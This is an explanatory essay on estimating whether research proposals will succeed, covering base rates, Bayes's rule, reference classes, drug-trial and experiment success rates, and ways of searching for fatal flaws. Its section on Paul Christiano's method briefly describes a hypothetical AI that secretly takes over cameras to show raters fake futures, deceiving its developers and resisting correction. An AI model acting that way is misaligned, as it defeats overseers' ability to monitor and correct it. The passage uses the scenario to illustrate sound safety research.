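# Judging whether a research proposal will work when most proposals fail

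## Two kinds of forecast about a research proposal

In many fields, most research proposals fail. People who fund, review or take up a proposal therefore have to estimate the chance that it will be an exception. They can use what the proposal contains, including its reasons for expecting success, and how similar proposals have fared. These two kinds of information often support opposite forecasts.

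A researcher can expect 95 of the next 100 proposals in her field to fail and still give one of them a 60% chance of working after she has worked through it and found no flaw. These beliefs are compatible because the first is about the whole group and the second is about a single proposal, which she now knows more about than the other 99.

If she reads those 99 in the same spirit and gives each of them 60% as well, her forecasts contradict each other. The number of successes a person expects in a group equals the sum of the probabilities she gives to its members, so a hundred probabilities of 60% add up to 60 expected successes, but she said she expected five. Her credence in a claim is the probability she gives it, and her average credence over a group should equal the share of the group she expects to succeed. This rule holds even if the proposals tend to succeed or fail together. She can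 still give a few proposals high probabilities. If she gives one proposal 60%, the other 99 have 4.4 expected successes to share, or a little over 4% each. If she gives eight proposals 60%, they use up 4.8 of her five expected successes, and she must give almost nothing to the remaining 92.

If proposal after proposal turns out better than she feared, she can decide that the field has improved and raise her figure of five. But she can't keep the five while giving each of the hundred proposals a 60% chance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) describes a small version of this mistake in *Calibration*. Someone in Toronto reads in an almanac that about one day in five brings precipitation, and puts the chance of precipitation today at 1/5. Asked about snow, he looks out at a cold, overcast December day and answers 1/3. The two answers are inconsistent, because snow is precipitation and so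 can't be more likely than precipitation. Each answer is sensible for the days he had in mind, but he based the first on all days and the second on cold December days.

Statisticians who test medical risk models run the same check by comparing the average predicted risk with the rate at which the event occurred. *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* ranks this as the least demanding of four levels of accuracy. A researcher who gives every proposal 5% passes without reading any of them, and one who gives 60% to eight hopeless proposals and almost nothing to the rest may pass too. Weather forecasters face a harder test, which van Fraassen also describes. It should rain on 60% of the days for which they forecast a 60% chance, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score, which is the usual measure of their performance, also tends to reward probabilities close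 to zero or one. By that standard, reading proposals is worth the effort because it lets the researcher give some of them far more than 5% and others less while keeping the same average.

### The terms, and Bayes's rule

When the researcher looks for a flaw, she is using object-level reasoning, which is about the proposal's content (its mechanism, assumptions and steps). Her figure of 95 failures comes from meta-level reasoning, which is about how reliable such proposals, their authors or their judges tend to be, and doesn't use the proposal's content. If she recalled that the last three proposals she admired had all failed, she would also be using meta-level reasoning, about her own reliability as a judge.

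A base rate is the share of cases in a specified group, called the reference class, that had a specified outcome. "Most proposals fail" is not yet a base rate because it doesn't specify which proposals or what counts as failing.

Bayes's rule connects a base rate with evidence about a particular case. It is easiest to use with odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning, which has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

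odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the proposal works, divided by its probability if the proposal does not work. A ratio of one does not change the odds, and a ratio below one lowers them.

Suppose the researcher starts from her base rate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A pilot experiment then gives a good result, which she judges ten times as probable if the proposal works as if it does not. Her odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. That is much higher than 5%, but the proposal will still probably fail. To reach 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 28.5 instead of 10.

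So by saying 60%, she implicitly assumes that she would nearly always have found a flaw in a proposal that was going to fail. If she often misses fatal problems, finding none should raise her estimate much less.

### Where the inside view and the outside view come from

The worry that people mishandle this multiplication goes back to experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they told 85 people that a panel had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that the panel had described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. Each description had the same likelihood ratio for both groups, so by Bayes's rule the odds in the second group should have been 5.44 times the odds in the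 first. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, so the second group's odds were only about 1.2 times the first's.

When participants had no description of the man they were judging, they used the base rate correctly, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But the experimenters had also written a description of a well-liked and able man called Dick that contained nothing relevant to his profession. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so even an uninformative description was enough to make participants ignore the base rate. A research proposal is a far longer description than Dick's, and its author has written it to persuade.

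Four years later, Kahneman and Tversky built on the finding in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, by distinguishing two kinds of information. Singular information is evidence about the case at hand, and distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the sales figures of novels are distributional. They added that distributional information differs from a Bayesian prior, because a prior is whatever one believed before the latest evidence arrived, while distributional information is data that can arrive at any time. Someone who reads a proposal first and looks up the field's record afterwards still has a base rate to take into account.

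The same report describes the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take even after years of overruns. Kahneman and Tversky blamed an "internal approach", in which the planner thinks through the parts of the project and does not ask how long such projects usually last. They did not think wishful thinking fully explained the error, because people often make it even when they are penalized for it. Part of the reason is that a project can be delayed in many ways. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds, and although each mishap is unlikely, the chance of at least one may be substantial. Likewise, if an argument has ten independent steps that are each 95% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only about 60%.

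Kahneman and Tversky also noted that people neglect distributional information more when they know a case in detail or are deeply involved in it. This applies to everyone who has written a proposal and to most people who have spent a month on one.

The best-known example comes from Kahneman's own career. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) described it in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, an article about decision makers' tendency to treat each problem as unique. The passage is available online as *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team developing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how many months they would need to produce a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long other teams that had built a course from nothing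 had taken from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% of them had given up. Of the others, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought this team's resources and potential were, if anything, slightly below average.

Nobody challenged the figures or proposed stopping. The team finished about eight years later. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then, and the textbook was never used. He also records that the expert's own written estimate was among the optimistic ones. The expert knew the history of the other teams but had not thought to apply it to his own team until somebody asked.

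Kahneman and Tversky later named the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case, and the outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases.

The story is weak evidence because it compares one project with a handful of others that one man could remember. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke and says it should not count in favour of the method. His general argument for the outside view is that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. The forecaster should start from that estimate and then adjust it for what is particular to the case.

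Firmer support comes from studies of ordinary deadlines. The online forum LessWrong summarises one by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished, on average, one day before it. When asked, they said they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, but they had not used that experience in their forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should forecast even large technological changes from a class of similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, objects that this year's essay resembles last year's far more closely than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture. When the resemblance is loose, he says, each side picks the class that suits it and the argument makes no progress. Research proposals fall somewhere between essays and inventions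 in how closely they resemble past cases. Those in one field share methods, incentives and ways of failing, but researchers usually write a new one because they think it differs from earlier ones in some important way.

### A dispute about the words

The two terms have since spread well beyond forecasting from records, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argued that people should stop using them. He had heard people use “outside view” to mean forecasting from a reference class, extending a trend, deferring to experts or to conventional wisdom, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction, and having a hunch that something is improbable. His list for “inside view” was just as mixed, ranging from detailed causal models to deference to a few trusted people. One well-known model of AI progress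 appeared on both lists.

Kokotajlo thought most of these methods were appropriate in some situations. He objected to people using the term "outside view" to claim research support that their forecasts lack. The research supports forecasts based on frequencies in a class of similar cases, but a person can say "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" when he only feels that the idea is strange. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all. He was relying on his memory of conversations, so the figure deserves little weight, but the term is ambiguous. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records another sense, in which the inside view is what a person concludes alone and the outside view also takes account of other people's disagreement. In that sense, someone can take an unfavorable outside view of a proposal without counting any past cases.

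Later reviewers of the post defended the contrast. One thought the ban was far too absolute, because misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful concept and asking people what they mean would be enough. Another kept using both terms because one list seemed to involve attention to general regularities and the other attention to mechanisms, but did not take the labels to imply that either kind of thinking was better or had scientific support. Kokotajlo called the moderate version "very sensible" but stood by his stronger one, adding that much depended on whether the ban helped or harmed real conversations, which nobody had measured.

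Using two pairs of terms would give both sides most of what they want. "Object-level" and "meta-level" reasoning can name the broad contrast that the reviewers valued, without implying scientific backing. "Outside view" can then keep its original, narrow meaning of a forecast from the record of similar cases, and "inside view" can mean a forecast from the details of the case. Deference to experts is meta-level reasoning but not an outside view in this sense, and whether it should override a person's own analysis is a separate dispute. A sense that an idea is odd is neither an inside view nor an outside view until somebody says what is odd about it or how often ideas of that sort have failed.

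Keeping the two kinds of reasoning apart guards against two mistakes. One is ignoring the record because the case looks good. A person who does this seldom notices, since each verdict seems reasonable on its own. The mistake shows only when she adds up her forecasts and gets 60 successes in a field where she expects five. The other mistake is dismissing the case unread because the record is bad. That treats a 5% chance as zero, or as something that nothing in the proposal could change. By the researcher's own estimate, about five of the hundred proposals on her desk will work, and she can't tell which if she reads none of them.

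## Defining success and finding a base rate

The researcher's figure of five successes in a hundred depends on what counts as a success and which past proposals she includes. Changing either can move the figure tenfold. She should write both down before she studies the proposal, because once she has reached a verdict it is tempting to pick the definition and the comparison that fit it.

### Four standards of success

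A proposal for a drug that limits the damage from head injuries could succeed in four senses. It works as written if the drug does what the proposal describes, in the form it describes. It works after repair if the developers have to change the dose or timing but keep the basic idea. It yields a useful part if the drug does nothing for head injuries but helps patients with another condition, or if other laboratories adopt a technique from the project. It works at the reliability its use demands if doctors can safely give the drug to the patients they see. The required reliability depends on the use, so a film recommendation is good if it pleases six viewers in ten, while a cipher is useless even if it resists nine attacks in ten.

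Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, applied several definitions of success to the same set of drugs. They reviewed experiments from 1990 to 2010 on treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. Of the treatments that had gone on to human trials, 83 were drugs with enough clinical data to classify.

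| What counts as a success | Drugs out of 83 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a new kind of drug for the injury studied in animals | 3 | 3.6% |
| The above, plus approvals for that injury with a caveat (for example, an earlier drug of the same class had led the way) | 7 | 8.4% |
| The above, plus approvals in some countries only | 12 | 14.5% |
| The above, plus approvals for a different condition | 41 | 49.4% |
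| Approval of a new kind of drug for the injury, after allowing for later safety problems | 1 or 2 | 1.2–2.4% |

The 3.6% is closest to "works as written", and the 49.4% to "yields a useful part". The 49.4% overstates how often a proposal yields a useful part, because it includes statins, which were approved for their effect on cholesterol and not because of any experiment on injured rats. The review has no separate figure for "works after repair", but it treats every dose and schedule of a drug as the same drug, so the 3.6% may already include some repairs.

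The last row is closest to the reliability that medicine demands, and growth hormone shows why its figure is so low. Growth hormone is one of the three clear successes, as a treatment for burns. But in a trial with 532 intensive-care patients, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others, and doctors now avoid giving it to critically ill adults.

Whether most of these 83 drugs failed depends on what counts as failure. The success rate was 3.6%, but only 15 of the drugs had definitively failed in trials, while 27 were still experimental or had no route to approval.

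The music service Spotify faces the same choices when it counts its online experiments. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, about 12% of the experiments in its two busiest divisions find an improvement worth releasing, but about 64% produce a finding the company can act on. The 64% includes experiments showing that a change does harm or reliably does nothing. When a bug spoils an experiment and the team runs it again, Spotify counts two experiments, which measures success "as written". Merging them would measure success "after repair" and raise the 64%. Similarly, Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed as written because it had a serious gap, but succeeded after repair when he and Richard Taylor closed the gap the following year.

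The right standard depends on what the person will do with the answer. A hospital planning to use a treatment needs the reliability standard, whereas a funder of early research may be content with a useful part. The researcher has to use the same standard for the base rate and the proposal. If she takes her base rate from drugs that won approval and then asks only whether the proposed idea is promising, she is using two different standards.

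### The reference class problem

Once she has a standard, she needs past cases to apply it to. Every proposal belongs to many groups with different success rates. A proposed cancer drug might also be a biologic (a drug made from living cells), a large company's product, and a team's second attempt after its first failed. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem.

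Many philosophers regarded the reference class problem as a special difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe. A theory that allows any consistent set of credences avoids the problem, but only because it gives no guidance on which credences to hold. Hájek answered that all probability is conditional. A drug has one chance of approval given that it is a biologic and another given who is paying for the trials, but no unconditional chance. He conceded that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, since a person still has to decide which condition to use.

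Base rates can differ a good deal between classes. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* puts the chance of getting from first human trials to US approval at 9.1% for biologics and 5.7% for conventional small molecules. Narrowing the class can change the figure further. Mukaida and Maeda (2025), in *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs*, looked at drugs whose first human trial began between 2007 and 2017. Of 261 such trials in the United States, 27 led to approval there, or about 10%. Japan had 22 trials and six approvals, or about 27%.

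The 27% is an imprecise base rate for a company planning its first trial in Japan. Six successes in 22 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 13% to 48%, using the usual 95% interval, while the American figures narrow the range to between 7% and 15%. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer examples, so its rate is less precise. The higher Japanese rate may also reflect who sponsors the trials rather than where they are run. The 20 largest drug companies sponsored 82% of the trials in Japan but fewer than half of those in the United States. If the rate is higher because large companies choose better candidates, a small firm would not improve its chances by running its trial in Japan.

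*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 reply to this literature, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for forecasters who predict many cases at once. If two forecasting methods disagree about a large group of cases, the forecaster can use the outcomes in that group to see which method was further off and correct it. But the paper also says that statistics alone cannot resolve the problem for an individual case. The approach is therefore available to a funding agency with decades of applications, but not to a researcher with one unusual proposal.

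She can still choose sensibly by starting with the widest class whose members aimed at the same standard of success and could fail in the same ways. She should narrow it only by features that plausibly change the rate and were observable before the outcome. If two reasonable classes give 5% and 15%, she should try both figures and see whether her decision changes. She also has to avoid using the same fact twice. If she restricts the class to proposals with good pilot results, the base rate already reflects the pilot, so she can't then raise her odds because this proposal's pilot went well.

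### When the class is small

Suppose only twelve earlier proposals closely resemble the one under review, and all twelve failed. The observed success rate is zero, but twelve failures don't show that success is impossible. If the true success rate were 5%, all twelve would fail 54% of the time. Even at 20%, all twelve would fail about 7% of the time.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability for the next case. For *s* successes in *n* tries it gives

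(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

so 0 successes in 12 tries gives 1/14, or about 7%. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every success rate between zero and one is equally probable. It then weights each possible rate *p* by the probability that such a rate would produce twelve failures, which is (1 − *p*)¹², and takes the average. The integral of *p*(1 − *p*)¹² from zero to one is 1/182, the integral of (1 − *p*)¹² is 1/13, and dividing the one by the other gives 1/14. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

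The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption that gives more weight to rates close to zero or one. He wanted a rule that gives the same answer whether the unknown quantity is expressed as a rate, as odds or on some other scale. His prior adds half a success and half a failure, so the formula becomes (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1), and 0 in 12 gives about 4%.

With so few cases, the gap between 7% and 4% comes entirely from the starting assumption. Both rules also give 50% before any cases are in, which is strange in a field where most proposals fail. The researcher can do better by basing the imaginary cases on the wider class. If the wider rate is 5%, she can add one success and nineteen failures to the twelve real failures, which gives 1/32, or about 3%. The choice matters more when the small class has done well. With two successes in twelve, Laplace's rule gives 21%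 and Jeffreys's 19%, but using the wider class gives only 9%. The number of imaginary cases depends on how similar she judges the two classes to be. If she added two hundred instead of twenty, her estimate with two successes would be about 6%.

All three calculations treat the cases as independent draws with the same unknown rate, and the new proposal as one more draw. If the twelve failed because they all relied on the same faulty measuring instrument, they provide little more evidence than a single failure would, and a thirteenth proposal that uses a different instrument doesn't belong in the class.

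### Recorded success rates in four fields

Drug development has some of the largest records. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* estimates, from 2014 to 2023 data, that a drug entering its first phase of human trials has a 6.7% chance of approval. This figure is the product of four success rates: 47% in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 28% in Phase II, 55% in Phase III and 92% for the regulator's decision. The dataset contains 10,954 programs, each for one drug and one disease, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

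Counting by drug instead gives a higher rate. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, followed active ingredients at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022 and stopped at the first approval. They found 274 approvals for 2,092 ingredients, or 13.1%. The companies' individual rates averaged 14.3% and ranged from 8% to 23%. If a company tries an ingredient against five diseases and gets it approved for one, this count includes one success, while the other includes one success and four failures. The two studies also cover different companies and years, so the unit explains only part of the gap.

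Neither rate measures how often a drug would have worked. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined published studies of why drugs fail in trials. On average, about 77% of failures had biological causes, such as weak effects or poor safety, and the rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed ones. Several of the authors belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in the 77% figure being high. The other failures matter when judging whether an idea was sound, because a company can abandon a good drug when a competitor reaches the market first.

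Online experiments are much cheaper and faster than trials, and most of them fail too. A company shows a product change to a random group of users and compares them with users who see the old version. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% at Airbnb's search team. A success is a change that the company believes truly improved its chosen measure. The companies did not all count successes the same way, so the figures are rough. Spotify's 12% is in the same range, although some of its experiments test infrastructure changes that nobody expected to help users.

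In machine learning, nearly every paper that proposes a method reports an improvement, so the informative counts come from people who retest the methods under equal conditions. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested many proposed changes to the transformer, the design behind most language models, in one shared setting. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Of those that helped, most were either minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase the study used.

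*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) similarly compared ten optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Earlier papers had reported that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. After Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. A 10% advantage could still save a lot of money on large training runs, but it is smaller than the optimizers' inventors reported, so whether such an optimizer counts as a success again depends on the standard.

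Large replication projects have run this kind of check on whole disciplines. As Kohavi and colleagues recount, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015 and got statistically significant results in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and found a significant effect in the same direction in 13. Across all 21, the average effect was about half the original size. These projects start with findings that had already worked once and passed peer review, so they measure how often an apparent success survives. The share of new research ideas that succeed should be lower. Replications can also miss real effects, and one with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five.

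### Unpublished failures and late flaws

A success rate calculated from published papers will be too high if failures are published less often than successes. Suppose 100 teams try an idea and 10 succeed. If all 10 publish but only 30 of the 90 unsuccessful teams do, the papers will show 10 successes in 40 attempts, a rate of 25% instead of the true 10%.

Entwistle and colleagues think something like this happened with injury treatments. Four of them, including the hormone progesterone, had moved from animal studies to human trials unusually often, but none showed a clear benefit in people. Half of the twelve animal studies of progesterone had led to a trial, yet two large trials with a total of about 2,000 patients found that it did not help patients with brain injuries. The reviewers suggest that laboratories selectively published favorable results, which made the treatments look better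 than they were.

Some successes later turn into failures. Thirteen industry-sponsored trials of rhBMP-2, a bone-growth protein, reported no adverse events in 780 patients. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used it in the neck, and independent reviewers later found far more harm than the trials had reported. Anyone calculating a success rate before the warning would have counted the protein as an unqualified success. Of the seven drugs that the review classed as successes for the injury studied, with or without caveats, six later had major safety problems. This happens in other fields too. An attack broke a finalist in the US government's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography after years of public review.

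A statistical test also produces false successes at a predictable rate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments and 80 of the changes are real improvements, matching Airbnb's 8% success rate. A test with the usual settings will detect 64 of the 80. It will also show an improvement for about 23 of the 920 changes that do nothing. So about 87 changes look like improvements, and 26% of those are false. At Microsoft's success rate of 33%, only about 6% would be. Reported successes are therefore least reliable in the fields with the lowest base rates. Kohavi says Airbnb's search team dealt with this by rerunning borderline experiments.

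Unfinished work, by contrast, makes the success rate look too low, because a count of successes to date treats ongoing projects as failures. Schuhmacher and colleagues could not correct for trials that were still running when their study period ended in 2022. The best remedy is to follow everything that started in a given period and wait long enough for the outcomes, as Entwistle and colleagues did by stopping at papers from 2010.

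### When a base rate goes stale

If forecasters wait until a body of research has revealed its flaws, it may no longer resemble today's research. Filipova and colleagues found that the average failure rate of drugs in human trials was about 90% in the 1960s, fell to 80% in the 1980s and rose to 91% in the 2010s. A forecaster who used the 1980s rate in the 2010s would have expected about twice as many successes as occurred.

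A success rate can also change because people work differently. Norstella reports that Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three-year period. One reason is that developers now measure biological signs of an effect early and stop sooner when they see none. Some of the extra Phase I failures are therefore drugs that would once have failed later and at greater expense.

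The newest figures suggest that success rates may change again. IQVIA (2026) found overall success rates steady but reported 75% success in Phase I for programs at emerging companies that used AI. If those programs then matched the average success rates for later stages in Norstella's data, about 11% of them would reach approval, compared with 6.7% overall. That would be a real improvement, but most drugs would still fail. Whether the improvement lasts will depend on Phase II, which has the lowest success rate of any stage.

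Mathematics has changed far more abruptly. For decades, anyone who heard that someone had solved a famous problem could safely assume the proof was wrong. The best-documented case is P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Gerhard Woeginger collected attempts to answer it on *The P-versus-NP page*. When the list had 43 papers, he wrote that only one had passed peer review and won general acceptance, and that it showed only that a certain approach would never work (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *P = NP?*). By 2016 the list had 116 entries, according to the encyclopedia article *P versus NP*. Of these, 61 concluded that P equals NP and 49 that it does not, so at least 49 must be wrong.

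A list like this exaggerates how hopeless such claims are, because a correct proof would have settled the question and ended the list. A fairer count would include problems that mathematicians did solve, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, but the success rate would still be very low. Many readers stopped expecting the proofs to work. Computational Complexity's *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015) rules out in advance that a proof of P = NP would succeed, but allows that it might contain an idea for speeding up known algorithms. This lowers the standard for success from "works as written" to "yields a useful part".

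In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, a way to decide within ten minutes whether a paper claiming a breakthrough was worth reading. Some of the signs concern presentation. He estimated that at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs were not written in TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics. Other signs concern content, such as a conflict with a known impossibility result or methods that seem too weak for the problem. He warned that a paper could pass all ten tests and still be wrong. He also dismissed the suggestion that authors should write their proofs so that a computer could check them, comparing it to telling an emergency room that people ought to wear seat belts. Two years later, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, he thanked the experts who had needed only days to find fatal flaws in a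 widely publicized attempt by Vinay Deolalikar.

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July mathematicians working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample takes very little time to verify. In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result has a proof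 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

"Claims to have settled a famous problem" is now too broad a class to be useful, and so is "claims by AI systems." How a claim has been checked matters most. If Lean has accepted a complete proof, and mathematicians agree that the formal statement expresses the original problem, a reader can start close to certainty. Woeginger's list has almost no bearing on such a proof, since none of the papers on it had to pass a comparable test. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs slightly in meaning from the original problem, and people can check that without following the whole proof. A counterexample that anyone can verify by calculation is about as safe. A written proof that independent experts have worked through also deserves high confidence, but somewhat less, because experts sometimes miss errors.

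The old failure rate is still the best starting point for a long proof that nobody has checked, unless the proof's source has a record of claims that held up. Aaronson's signs about presentation have lost most of their value now that a language model can typeset any argument neatly and cite the right predecessors. His signs about content still work, because an argument that would also prove something false is wrong whether a person or a model wrote it.

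The successes of 2026 don't show how often an AI system solves the problems it attempts, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. The record of announced proofs that passed the same checks can help someone judge whether a new proof is correct, but predicting whether a model will solve a particular problem next year requires the record of attempts, including the failures. Most research proposals also need a record of attempts, since they describe work that nobody has done yet. Few of them will ever be verifiable with anything like the proof checker Lean. A drug still has to go through Phase II, and an optimizer still has to beat a carefully tuned AdamW on a large model.

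## Examining the proposal, and how reliable such examinations are

Once the researcher has a base rate to start from, she can examine the proposal itself. She needs a systematic way to look for problems and a realistic idea of how many she misses.

A reviewer looks for a fatal flaw, one that prevents the proposal from meeting its stated standard of success and can't be fixed without changing its basic idea. Most flaws are not fatal. For example, a team can enlarge an experiment that is too small or replace a faulty instrument. But if a treatment works only in the first ten minutes after an injury and ambulances take an hour to arrive, a better experiment won't get the treatment to patients in time.

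### Searching for a fatal flaw

Suppose a reviewer is judging a proposal to test, in people with head injuries, a drug that reduces swelling in rats with such injuries. She starts by listing the claims the proposal depends on. The drug has to reach the injured tissue, and patients have to get it early enough. Swelling has to cause much of the lasting damage in people, as it does in rats. The dose that protects the brain has to be safe, and the trial has to measure something that would reveal the benefit. The author may have defended only two of these claims and assumed the rest. To check whether a claim belongs on the list, the reviewer can ask whether the proposal could still succeed if the claim were false.

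Next she looks for a counterexample to each claim, a real or possible case in which it is false. If the rats received the drug fifteen minutes after the injury, a patient who reaches hospital after two hours is a counterexample to the claim about timing. How much a counterexample matters depends on how general the claim is. One exception refutes a claim about every case, as happened to the Jacobian conjecture, but a few late patients matter little if most arrive in time.

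This search covers only the claims she thought to list. The premortem, a procedure devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, can bring up others. According to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, members of an organisation imagine that a year has passed and their plan was a disaster, and each spends a few minutes writing a history of what happened. The researcher might imagine that the drug trial found no benefit, and write that the hospitals had enrolled patients with mild cases who would have recovered anyway. She could easily have left that problem off her list because it has nothing to do with the drug.

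The evidence for premortems is thin. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. It cites 1989 experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but those examined the explanations people produced without testing whether the explanations were correct. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident already. A premortem is worth doing because it takes only a few minutes, but these studies don't show that it uncovers more fatal flaws.

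Finally, she should give the proposal to people who want to find flaws in it. A friend who reads it as a favour has little reason to spend a week on the weakest step, but a rival or someone paid for finding mistakes does. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) paid students this way to check a dataset for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. A student earned $5 for each item, but lost $3 to any other student who found an error in it. Over four rounds of checking, the share of items found to be mislabelled fell from 11% to 2.5%.

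### Building and breaking by turns

In *My research methodology* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this search as his main way of working. He thinks of a method for training an AI system to do roughly what its developers want. Then he tries to tell a plausible story in which that method produces a system that deceives them and resists correction. If he succeeds, he repairs or replaces the method and tries again.

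In one of Christiano's examples, people watch videos of predicted futures and rate them, and an AI system searches for plans that lead to highly rated videos. In his story, the system comes to understand the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows a fiction more attractive than any real future. He doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, and he considers that enough reason to look for a better method.

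He examines the failure stories just as closely. He imagined a later method failing on a system that predicts events by simulating physics in complete detail, then noticed that this was impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself. But he soon found a consistent version of the story, in which the system uses a simpler model that is still foreign to human thinking, so the method failed after all.

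When he can't break a method, he specifies it in more detail, which makes a failure easier to find. When he has broken every method he can think of, he looks for mistakes in the failure stories, or tries to combine the stories into an argument that no method could work. A precise method that survived all this would be ready to implement. Even then, he expects to have good arguments and some years of unsuccessful searching for a plausible failure, but no proof of safety.

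Christiano's test is deliberately harsh, because a single plausible story of failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. That suits a cipher, whose attackers will look for the worst case, but it is too strict for judging whether a drug will help most patients. A proposal that fails the test may still have a good chance of working in practice. The test's main advantage is speed, because thinking of one way to fail takes much less time than finding out how a system behaves. Christiano put the chance of finding a method he could not break at 25–50% and listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the approach.

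A later report on AI alignment presented the method as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who attacks them. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends treating the dialogue as a cooperative game, since both players want a proposal that works. This helps because people often mistake the Breaker's argument that a proposal could fail for a prediction that it will.

### Multiplying the steps

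Once the researcher has a list of claims, she may want to give each one a probability and multiply. The calculation is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In *the multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that people who estimate the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages usually get a figure that is far too low. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, which comes to about 2% for all six. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied that Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

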